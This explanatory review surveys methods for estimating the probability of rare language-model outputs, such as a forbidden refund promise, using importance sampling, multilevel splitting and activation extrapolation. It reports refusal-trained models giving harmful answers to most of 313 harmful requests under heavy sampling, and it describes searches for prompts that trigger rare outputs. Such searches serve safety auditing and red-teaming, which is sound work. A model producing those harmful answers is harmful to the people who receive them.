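# Estimating the probability of rare language model outputs: exact tokens versus meanings

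## How do a rare token, string and meaning differ?

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often only part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different answers. Rare-output probability estimation means estimating how often a model produces a given kind of answer when that kind is too rare to show up in a practical number of samples.

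Such small probabilities matter because models answer so many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model answering a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produces one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at which the same rate would produce about 2,500 harmful outputs daily. A test of ten thousand answers before release would have a 99% chance of finding no harmful outputs.

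Much of the early work measured the probability of an exact target, such as one particular token. The failures people fear, like giving dangerous help or deceiving a user, are defined by their meaning. A model can word each of these in many ways, so the quantity to estimate is the total probability of all those wordings.

### The problem in symbols

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the task as efficiently estimating

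Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x follows the distribution D.

Here M is the model, x is a prompt, D is the distribution of prompts, and C is 1 when the output has a given property and 0 otherwise. For example, a shop might use a language model to answer customers and have a policy against refunds after thirty days. The prompt is a customer's message and the order details, D is the mix of messages the shop receives, and C is 1 when the answer promises a refund that the policy forbids.

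A case like this requires two changes to the notation. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, M(x) was a fixed function of the prompt, but a model that samples its answers can give a different M(x) each time, so the probability has to range over answers as well as prompts. C also has to depend on both the prompt and the answer, because "Yes, of course" promises a refund only if the customer has just asked for one. The judge that Angell and colleagues use (a judge is any program, model or person that decides whether an output belongs to the event) therefore takes both.

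The probability of a whole answer follows from the chain rule. Write y for the answer and y₁, y₂, y₃ for its tokens. Then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose the shop's model gives "We" a probability of 0.2, then " will" 0.1, then " refund" 0.00001, then " you" 0.5. The product, 10⁻⁷, is the probability that the answer begins with those four tokens. For the answer to end there, the model must produce its end-of-text symbol next. If that has probability 0.1, the complete answer has probability 10⁻⁸, so confusing the two quantities would introduce a tenfold error before any estimation. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them and calls the first the prefix probability.

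### From one token to an effect in the world

Events differ in how much text they admit and in what it takes to recognize them.

| Kind of event | In the refund example | What settles membership |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The next token is " refund" | Comparing two tokens |
| One token sequence | The answer is exactly "We", " will", " refund", " you" | Comparing two sequences |
| One string | The answer reads "We will refund you", however the tokens divide it | Comparing characters |
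| A listed set of strings | The answer differs from that sentence by at most two tokens | A fixed rule |
| A set defined by a judge | The answer promises a refund that the policy forbids | A judgment about meaning |
| An effect in the world | Money leaves the shop's account | The state of the account |

Wu and Hilton studied rare tokens. The event they considered was a chosen token getting the highest score of all tokens in the next position, in small models with one to four layers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they did the work, acknowledges in a post about the paper that this is unrealistic, since a developer who feared one specific token could block it with a filter. The behaviors that worry ARC involve long stretches of generated text or action in the world.

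The probability of a token sequence is only slightly harder to compute than that of a single token. If the model's probabilities are accessible, one pass over the text gives every factor in the chain rule, so no sampling is necessary.

A string's probability is harder to compute than a token's, because a tokenizer's vocabulary allows several ways to spell the same characters. "Refund" might be one token or "ref" followed by "und". Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, count 52 spellings of the word "Tokens" in the vocabulary of the Llama 2 model, and more than 10²⁶⁷ for the abstract of their own paper. The string's probability is the sum over all its spellings. Geh and colleagues prove that computing this sum exactly is #P-hard, which puts it among counting problems with no known efficient general method. In practice, the standard spelling usually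 has nearly all the probability. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, found that ignoring the other spellings shifts the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, and by more for text with long, complex words. For a text with a probability of one in a billion, a 0.5% shift in the logarithm changes the probability by about 11%, which matters little when the estimates may be wrong by factors of ten. A rare exception is the string "Hypnopaturist", for which Geh and colleagues report that the standard spelling has 0.04% of the probability and a different one has 99.48%.

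With a listed set the sum starts to matter. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, asked how readily models reproduce passages from their training data, and they counted near-copies as well as exact ones. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the Llama 1 13B model produced the exact continuation with probability 0.1431. Two near-copies brought the total to at least 0.3579. Membership here is a matter of counting edits, so nobody needs to interpret anything, yet the set is already beyond listing in full. For a passage of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the texts that differ by at most two substituted tokens number more than 10¹². (These probabilities also depend on the sampling settings. Cooper and colleagues let the model choose only among the 40 likeliest tokens at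 each step, which gives a great many texts a probability of exactly zero.)

A semantic event, the set of all outputs that mean or do a certain thing, has no such rule, so only a judge can determine whether an output belongs to it. ARC's post shows how to make a loose notion formal. For example, "the model writes buggy code" can mean that GPT-4, shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its reply with "YES". Another common judge is a score with a cutoff, which both Liu and colleagues and Angell and colleagues use to define their events. Such judges may err, but once the judge is specified, C is as well defined as it is for a token.

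Researchers often choose which kind of event to measure based on how much computation it takes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how likely a query is to draw out useful instructions for making a dangerous substance. They used three stand-ins: the probability of one exact sentence of instructions, the probability of a revealing keyword given the words before it in that sentence, and the share of sampled answers that contain the keyword anywhere. They say the third is closest to what they wanted to measure, but most of their experiments use the first two because those need only a single pass through the model instead of repeated sampling.

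The events furthest from a single token are defined by the effects of what a model writes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent (a model that can operate other software) issuing a combination of commands that deletes important data. Whether a command does any harm depends on whether the agent has permission to run it, so the text of the command isn't enough to identify the event. The relevant y is the whole record of what the agent did and how the other systems responded, and those systems may add randomness.

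### The sum over wordings

Call each exact text that belongs to an event E a wording of it. A model produces one complete answer at a time, so the wordings exclude one another and their probabilities add:

P(E | x) = Σ P(y | x), with the sum running over every y in E.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, wrote the probability of a meaning in this form. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of France. If "Paris" has probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" has probability 0.4, their shared meaning has probability 0.9. Under their definition, two texts share a meaning only if each implies the other in context, so their meanings are narrower than the events at issue in safety. "Promises a forbidden refund" covers answers that do not imply each other, such as a promise of the full price, a promise of half, and a two-paragraph apology that mentions the money in passing.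 A semantic event like this is a union of many meanings as Kuhn and colleagues define them.

The sum has too many terms to compute one by one. GPT-2, a small model by current standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Yang and colleagues calculate that this allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Many are gibberish, but finding out which ones belong to E would require running the judge on each. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) face the same problem with ordinary questions in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They do not have access to every possible class of meanings, so they sample answers and use the classes that appear. This works well enough for common meanings, but the sampled classes will almost always leave out a rare one.

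Adding the probabilities of only the known wordings gives a lower bound on P(E | x), because no term in the sum is negative. This is why Cooper and colleagues could write "at least" 0.3579. How close the bound is to the true value depends on how the probability is spread across wordings. If a million different refund promises each have probability 10⁻¹², their total probability is 10⁻⁶, and an exact calculation for any one of them underestimates that total by a factor of a million.

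### Chance in the prompt and chance in the answer

The refund failure can be rare for two quite different reasons. Perhaps one customer message in a million sets it off, and sets it off every time. Or perhaps every message carries a one-in-a-million risk that the sampling goes astray. Both give the same overall figure, as the formula shows:

P(E) = Σ D(x) × P(E | x), with the sum running over prompts.

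Jones and colleagues call P(E | x) the elicitation probability, meaning the probability that one fixed prompt produces the behavior when the model's answer is sampled. In the first case, it is 1 for one message in a million and 0 for the rest. In the second, it is 10⁻⁶ for every message. A shop could deal with the first case by finding and intercepting the one message that triggers the behavior, but the second case has no such message.

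In Wu and Hilton's setup, only the prompt is random. Their models always output the highest-scoring token, so each prompt either triggers the target or does not, and the probability is the share of prompts that do. Parulekar and Liu (2026) use the same setup in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues instead hold the prompt fixed and study how the answers to it vary. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also fix the prompt in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, where they asked how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read.

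Jones and colleagues work with both. They measure elicitation probabilities for a sample of queries and extrapolate to the much larger number a deployed model will receive. One of the quantities they forecast is the aggregate risk, the chance that n queries, answered once each, produce the behavior at least once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. Take a hundred queries, ninety-nine of them with a risk of one in a million and one with a risk of one half. The aggregate risk is just over 50%, and practically all of it comes from the one bad query.

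Testing each prompt once, using the model's most likely answer, can completely miss its rare answers. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always took the most likely token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. So we can't draw conclusions about rare answers from a result about rare prompts. The distinction between rare prompts and rare answers is also independent of the one between tokens and meanings. Wu and Hilton's setting differs from the refund case in both respects, so when a method fails to transfer, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible.

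### Three ways to estimate a small probability

Naive sampling draws n outputs from the model itself, counts the k that belong to the event, and estimates the event's probability as k/n. It only needs a way to recognize the event, so it works the same for a token, a string or a judged meaning. Its weakness is that rare events require many samples. If the true probability is p, the estimate has variance p(1 − p)/n and a typical relative error of about 1/√(pn). Reducing that error to ε takes roughly 1/(pε²) samples. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) describes this number as prohibitive at probabilities like 10⁻⁹. If the shop's model makes a forbidden promise once in a million answers, estimating that rate to within about 10% takes a hundred million answers.

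Seeing the failure just once takes fewer samples, but still many. If the failure has probability p, the chance of missing it in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, getting that chance below 5% takes about three million samples. With far fewer samples, the count is nearly always zero, and Wu and Hilton observe that a count of zero does not distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

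Two ways around this cost date from the 1950s, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). One is importance sampling. It draws from a different distribution q, the proposal, under which the event is common, and then corrects each sample by its relative probability under the real model:

P(E | x) = the average of [P(y | x) / q(y | x)] × C(x, y), with y drawn from q.

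Suppose a forbidden refund has only two wordings. "We will refund you" has probability 2 × 10⁻⁷ and "Your money is on its way" has probability 8 × 10⁻⁷, so the total is 10⁻⁶. A proposal that produces them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4 gives both the same weight, 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is the model's probability divided by the proposal's. Half of all samples are one of these wordings and the rest count as zero, so the average is 10⁻⁶. A thousand samples estimate it with a relative standard error of about 3%.

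Suppose a proposal produces the first wording half the time and the second once in a million. The formula still holds, because every wording has some chance of appearing. But a run of a thousand samples will almost certainly contain only the first wording, with weight 4 × 10⁻⁷, and give an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. This is five times too low, and nothing in the sample reveals the error. About one run in a thousand will include the second wording, whose weight is 0.8, and give an estimate about 800 times too high. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. It is a constant risk when the target is a meaning, but it cannot happen when the target is one exact sequence, because there is no second wording to miss.

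The problem gets worse as answers get longer, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. Small differences between the model and the proposal therefore compound. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens gives a weight of about 17,000.

The other old technique, multilevel splitting, replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones. It needs a score s that rises as an output gets closer to the event, and a ladder of thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < τ, where reaching τ means the event has occurred. Then

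P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ τ | s ≥ L_last),

where L_last is the final threshold before τ. For the shop, say that one answer in 10 mentions refunds, that one in 20 of those discusses whether this customer can have one, that one in 50 of those promises it, and that one in 100 of those promises goes against the policy. The product is one in a million. With 10,000 independent samples at each of the four stages, 40,000 in all, the relative error comes to about 13%. Naive sampling would need some 57 million answers to do as well.

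After the first stage, the samples must be independent draws from the answers that have already reached the previous threshold, and these can't be sampled directly from a model. Parulekar and Liu describe the usual remedy: discard the samples below the threshold, copy the survivors, and randomly alter the copies while keeping them above it. Liu and colleagues apply a related idea to partial answers. They copy the promising beginnings, divide the probability weight among the copies, and use the original model to continue each one.

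Splitting also needs a score that measures progress toward the rare event. For a single token, a natural choice is the gap between the model's score for that token and its score for the highest-scoring token. Whether an agent has deleted important data is a yes-or-no question, and Yang and colleagues point out that there may be no natural score for progress toward that outcome.

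## What have tests on single tokens found?

The most detailed comparisons of these techniques use single tokens as targets, because a researcher can then find the true probability by brute force and measure each estimate's error. Wu and Hilton (2024) built a benchmark for this and found that importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt) and estimates the rare probability from its tail. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu scored the same methods differently and found that activation extrapolation did better than importance sampling.

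### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton tested three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. Each has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and always outputs the token with the highest logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability. The prompts came from eight distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, Python tokens ending in a colon, English words, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. Each token in a prompt is chosen independently of the others, so the English prompts are strings of unrelated words. This independence makes a prompt's probability easy to compute by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

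For each pairing of a model with a distribution, the researchers chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ (fewer for hexadecimal prompts in the two larger models). To find those probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² prompts from each distribution, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token had the highest logit. Each run covers the whole vocabulary because every prompt adds one to some token's count. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ comes up only about four times, and Parulekar and Liu calculate that its "true" probability has a relative error of about 48%.

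The methods tested had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many calls, naive sampling has about an even chance of producing a token with probability 10⁻⁵ at least once, and a chance below 1% for a token with probability 10⁻⁷.

### Searching for prompts

Wu and Hilton's two importance sampling methods both favor prompts that raise the target's logit. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions in the prompt independent and changes the odds at each one. If Dᵢ(v) is the original probability of token v at position i, the proposal is

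qᵢ(v) ∝ Dᵢ(v) × exp(sᵢ(v) / T).

Here sᵢ(v) is a score for how much v contributes to the target's logit, and T is a temperature that controls how strongly the proposal favors high-scoring tokens. ITGIS uses the gradient to approximate linearly how much the logit would change if v replaced the current token, then averages this over prompts drawn from the proposal itself. A token whose score is five times the temperature has its odds multiplied by e⁵, about 148, compared with a token that scores zero. Each hit is then weighted by D(x)/q(x), as in ordinary importance sampling.

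This works badly when the effect of one token depends on another. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the post that accompanies the paper, gives the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt are the same. Suppose those tokens are hexadecimal digits, all equally likely. An "a" in the last position raises the logit only if the digit before it is also "a", and the same is true of every other digit. On average, all the digits get the same score, so the proposal doesn't favor any of them.

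Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole prompts instead:

q(x) ∝ D(x) × exp(zₜ(x) / T),

where zₜ(x) is the target's logit on prompt x. Sampling from this distribution directly would require a sum over every possible prompt, so MHIS takes a random walk through them:

1. Start from an ordinary prompt and pick a position at random.
2. Use the gradient at that position to draw a promising replacement token.
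3. Run the model on the edited prompt, then accept or reject the edit by a rule that makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to q.
4. Repeat until the walk has settled down, and treat the prompts it visits from then on as samples from q.

The weights D(x)/q(x) then equal exp(−zₜ(x)/T) times an unknown constant. The weights must average 1 under q, so the same samples can give an estimate of the constant.

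Each step of the walk takes a full forward and backward pass through the model. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues tried to reduce this computation. Like Wu and Hilton, they estimated the probability that a chosen token is the model's top prediction on a random prompt. They added a quick gradient-based test that discards poor edits before the model evaluates them, which cut the running time by 16.4% on the one-layer model with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, both their version and the original gave estimates far from the true values. Cao and colleagues suspect that, with only 2¹⁶ model calls and probabilities near 10⁻⁹, the walk rarely reaches any prompt that triggers the target.

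### Extrapolating from activations

Sometimes no practical search can find a triggering prompt. ARC's extreme case is a model that outputs a scrambled 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen code is computationally infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. Activation extrapolation is meant for situations like this because it never has to produce an example of the event.

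Wu and Hilton included a very simple version as a baseline. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit on each sampled prompt, fits a normal distribution to these differences, and computes the probability that the difference reaches zero. For instance, if the differences average −10 with a standard deviation of 2, the target has to be five standard deviations above its average, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Such estimates are very sensitive to the fit. With a standard deviation of 1.8, the answer would be about twenty times smaller. (In practice they use a slightly different formula that is close to this one in the tails.)

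Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses more of what is inside the model. It starts from the activation vector just before the model computes its logits, a list of 512 numbers in these models. Each logit is a linear function of that vector, so the activations for which the target wins form a region with flat sides, one for each rival token that could overtake it. The method then takes these steps:

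1. Record the vector for n random prompts.
2. Whiten the vectors, which means rescaling them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the shortest vector in the whitened space that makes the target win, and take its direction as d.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part a along d and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations that land in the target's region.

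With 2¹⁶ recorded vectors, there are 2³² combinations, as many as the prompts Wu and Hilton needed for the true probabilities. The calculation doesn't have to check each one, because for a given b, the values of a that give the target token the highest logit form a single interval. It can sort the a's and count how many fall inside that interval.

This method can estimate very small probabilities because it pairs every sampled a with every sampled b. Suppose the target wins only when a is in its top 0.01% and b has an equally rare property. If the two are independent, the event has probability 10⁻⁸. A sample of 65,536 vectors would probably not contain it, but would contain about 6.6 suitable a's and 6.6 suitable b's. These make about 43 winning combinations out of 4.3 billion, which is the correct probability of 10⁻⁸.

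In this example, if the rare a's never occur together with the rare b's in real prompts, the true probability is zero, but QLD still estimates 10⁻⁸. Whitening doesn't rule this out, because it removes correlation but not every kind of dependence. The method also relies on a and b contributing about equally to the event. If all the rarity were in b, the sample would probably contain no suitable b, and recombining the parts wouldn't help.

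### How Wu and Hilton ranked the methods

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero, and only the ratio of the two numbers matters, so a tenfold error costs the same at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. The direction of the error matters a great deal. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, while one ten times too high costs 1.4. For thousandfold errors the costs are about 992 and 5.9. (ARC's post prints the ratio the other way up, which would make overestimates the expensive ones. The form given here is the one that rewards honest estimates, and Parulekar and Liu use it too.)

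An estimate of exactly zero has an infinite loss, and the methods often gave zeros. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate p̂ with a × p̂ᶜ + b before scoring it, choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss on the targets other than the one being scored. After this adjustment, both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD. GLD was barely better than giving every target the same well-chosen number. ARC uses that constant estimate to represent naive sampling, whose estimates are almost all zero.

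ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate as linear functions and more sensitive to interactions between tokens. Results also varied a fair amount between the eight distributions. The importance sampling methods were relatively simple, and ARC says that more advanced ones, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, may have done even better.

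### What the adjustment hid

Parulekar and Liu object that choosing a, b and c requires knowing the true probabilities, which someone estimating a real risk doesn't. The adjustment can also hide serious faults. It turns every estimate of zero into b, which may be a reasonable guess for a typical target, and it can correct a method whose estimates are always ten times too high.

Their replacement, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, scores the estimates as they are:

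loss = ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The integral adds up a cost for every probability between the truth and the estimate. Dividing by (t + ε)^α makes small values of t more expensive, and a larger α increases the penalty for guessing too low. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. When averaging over targets, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by p^(α−2), so that a tenfold error costs nearly the same however rare the target is. With ε = 0, setting α to 2 gives back the Itakura–Saito loss. These are the costs of tenfold errors, ignoring ε, with the uses that Parulekar and Liu suggest:

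| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | Neutral comparison of methods |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 | Oversight of a product's safety |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.41 | Audit for catastrophic risks |

An optional weight makes the rarest targets count for more. The true probabilities of these targets are also the least certain, so a comparison that uses the weight partly measures noise in the benchmark.

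### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also propose an estimator called Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of text, and its score is the margin between the target token's logit and the highest other logit.

The method first records activations for 65,536 random prompts, whitens them, and assumes that each coordinate follows a Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. It then starts 2,000 copies of the search from recorded activations. At each stage, it sets the threshold so that about 40% of the copies meet it, then duplicates those to restore the number to 2,000. Each copy then takes 900 small random steps, biased toward activations that are typical under the assumed distribution, without dropping below the threshold. At 40% per stage, reaching a probability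 of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 stages.

The "gradient" in the name refers to the assumed distribution, not to the target's logit. The method needs no backward pass through the full model and doesn't have to find a real prompt that triggers the target. Its estimates depend heavily on the assumed distribution. On twelve targets with hexadecimal prompts, Parulekar and Liu found that 92% of estimates were at least a thousand times too low with a normal distribution, compared with 8% with the t distribution they chose and none with a still heavier-tailed one. The search may also reach activations that no possible prompt could produce, a problem that QLD shares.

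GA-AMLS is also slow. One estimate on the two-layer model took 408 seconds, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD.

### Which mistake costs more

The average losses on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with no adjustment to the estimates, were as follows (lower is better):

| α | Layers | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
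| 1.5 | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 2 | 1 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 2 | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

ITGIS and MHIS do so badly here largely because they often fail to find any triggering prompt and return zero. The exact size of their losses means little, because it depends on ε. At α = 2, with the ε used here, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 3,000 for a target of 10⁻⁹ and about 30 million for a target of 10⁻⁵. Parulekar and Liu report that the losses of both methods fall steeply as ε grows. They also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results. So the ranking changed for at least two reasons besides the new formula: the zeros are now visible, and QLD now works better.

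Whether QLD or GA-AMLS does better depends on how heavily the loss penalizes overestimates relative to underestimates. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS has the lower loss in 20 of the 24 pairings of model and distribution. At α = 2, QLD has the lower loss in all 24, on the same estimates. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and the loss at α = 2 penalizes overestimates only lightly. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token, and a few severe underestimates are enough to make its average loss high. On the two-layer model, hexadecimal prompts account for over 90% of GA-AMLS's loss at α = 2. They also cause the near tie on that model at α = 1.5, where the average losses without them would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

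GA-AMLS's lead at α = 1.5 also depends partly on the noisiest targets. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens that appeared fewer than 20 or 50 times in the 4.3 billion prompts, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model. Its advantage is mostly on rare targets. For tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times, a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ or more, QLD was better on the two- and four-layer models.

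Parulekar and Liu conclude that QLD may be better for auditing catastrophic failures, and that GA-AMLS suits cases where false alarms cause serious problems. But QLD doesn't overestimate reliably enough to provide a safety margin. At α = 2, the loss from an overestimate on this benchmark can't exceed about 20, because no estimate can exceed 1. QLD's average loss for hexadecimal prompts on the two-layer model was about 14,600, so some of its estimates there must have been far too low.

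Multiplying GA-AMLS estimates by a safety factor wouldn't solve the problem either, because the factor would have to be very large. Across tokens within a pairing, the standard deviation of GA-AMLS's errors ranges from 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten, or a factor of 5 to more than 1,000. For QLD, it ranges from 0.6 to 1.8 powers of ten, or a factor of 4 to about 60. Even on models this small, an estimate for any one token can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

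### Wrong answers instead of tokens

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to wrong answers on school mathematics problems, rather than to a token. The names and numbers in each problem vary, such as how many balls a juggler has and what fraction of them are blue. The model answers each problem several times, and the event occurs when the majority answer is wrong. Many different texts can give a wrong answer, but recognizing one only requires comparing it with the correct number.

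Their method needs no access to the model's internals. It first samples the names and numbers uniformly and records which problems the model gets wrong. It then makes the values in those problems more likely and repeats the process. The final estimate reweights the samples in the usual way. To prevent huge weights, some of the samples still come from the original distribution. If a tenth of them do, no weight can exceed ten.

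This works because the failures are concentrated in certain prompts. When OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b ran at low reasoning effort, about 82% of its failures on the juggling problem occurred when the fraction was 2/7. In one case it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another problem, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. The reduction grew with the number of votes. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on one problem, it rose from 3.7 times with four votes to 16.4 times with sixteen. Voting removes errors caused by chance in a single answer, so the remaining errors depend mostly on the prompt, and a search over prompts can find them.

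Kim and colleagues measured error rates of about 0.01% to 0.1%, far higher than those in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. They left out pairings of model and problem where failures were too rare for a reliable estimate. Their method uses only sampled failures to update its proposal distribution, so a round of sampling without any failures leaves the distribution unchanged. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, the first round would almost certainly contain none.

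### What the methods need from the event

Each of these methods uses something that a single token provides but a semantic event may not. Kim and colleagues' method, in the last row, requires much less than the others.

| Method | Use of the target's logit | Use of a region in activation space | Checks for the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | Its gradient | None | One for each sampled prompt |
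| MHIS | Its value and gradient | None | One for each sampled prompt |
| GLD | Its value | None | None, only the fitted tail |
| QLD | Only to define the region | A region with flat sides | 2³² combinations, by sorting |
| GA-AMLS | Its value | All activations where the margin is at least zero | One for each step of the search |
| Kim and colleagues' method | None | None | One for each majority answer |

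The logit is useful because it changes gradually. On a prompt where another token scores higher, the target's logit still shows how close the target came, and the gradient shows which edits would bring it closer. The model has no single number for "the answer promises a forbidden refund," so there is nothing to differentiate until someone chooses a substitute. Yang and colleagues also rely on differentiable quantities, such as token probabilities, to train a proposal distribution in their single-token tests, which use a fixed prompt. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, with training included.

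The acceptance region is simple because whether the model outputs a given token depends on one activation vector and a set of linear comparisons. A refund promise is spread over many tokens, each with its own activations, and each token the model picks affects the ones after it, so no single vector determines whether the promise occurs. GLD and QLD have an advantage in more realistic settings because they don't require the probability of a prompt. ARC therefore expects that they could work unchanged on natural prompts written by another model, though they would still estimate only the probability of single tokens.

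Checking whether a token has the highest logit takes almost no compute and is never wrong. GA-AMLS depends on this most, because one estimate of a 10⁻⁹ event takes about 40 million checks with 2,000 copies, 900 steps and 23 stages. If a language model had to read an answer and judge its meaning for each check, the method in its current form would need far too much compute. The quick, exact token check also makes the filter that ARC mentions easy to build.

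The benchmark also depends on cheap checks. Wu and Hilton could find the true probabilities of thousands of tokens because their models were tiny and they could use each run of 4.3 billion prompts for every target token. For a semantic event, a judge would have to check every output. At a hundredth of a cent per check, that would cost about $430,000 for one event, one model and one distribution of prompts.

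## How much of a meaning's probability does one wording carry?

The probability of one typical sentence can be a poor measure of how likely a whole failure is, even though an exact sentence is almost as easy to score as a token.

The sentence's probability is only a lower bound, and how far it falls short depends on the wording's share, the fraction of all failures that use exactly those words:

P(w | x) = P(E | x) × (share of w under prompt x).

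If the shop's model makes a forbidden refund promise with probability 10⁻⁶, and one in ten of those promises reads "We will refund you", that sentence has probability 10⁻⁷. The share varies from prompt to prompt, so a developer can't measure it once and then multiply every sentence probability by ten to get the probability of a promise.

### When the ranking reverses

Suppose two customer messages can each lead a language model to make a forbidden promise. Message A does so with probability 10⁻⁴, spread evenly over about a million wordings of the promise. Message B does so with probability 10⁻⁶, always in the words "We will refund you", which is also one of A's wordings.

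| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any forbidden promise | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Share of "We will refund you" | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Probability of "We will refund you" | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |

Message A is 100 times more likely than message B to lead to a forbidden promise. If a million customers sent each message, A would lead to about 100 such promises and B to about one. But the exact sentence is 10,000 times more likely after B, so a shop that compared only that sentence's probability would block B.

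A reply can easily have a million wordings, since two equally likely choices of words at each of twenty places give 2²⁰, or about a million. Message A might be a long complaint that invites a long apology, while message B asks for a one-line answer.

Scoring more sentences helps only as much as it raises their combined share of the failure probability. With a thousand of A's wordings on the list, A's score rises to 10⁻⁷, which is still a tenth of B's. A sentence ranks two prompts correctly as long as its share of the failure probability differs between them by a smaller factor than the failure probability itself does. Here the failure probability differs by a factor of 100 and the share by a factor of a million.

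### Spellings and near copies

How much a wording's share of the probability varies in practice depends on what counts as another wording. In the mildest case, the wordings are the same string split into different tokens, and the standard tokenization usually has nearly all the probability. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) attribute this to models being trained on text in its standard tokenization. They found that much of the remaining probability belongs to similar tokenizations, such as one that differs only by splitting one token in two.

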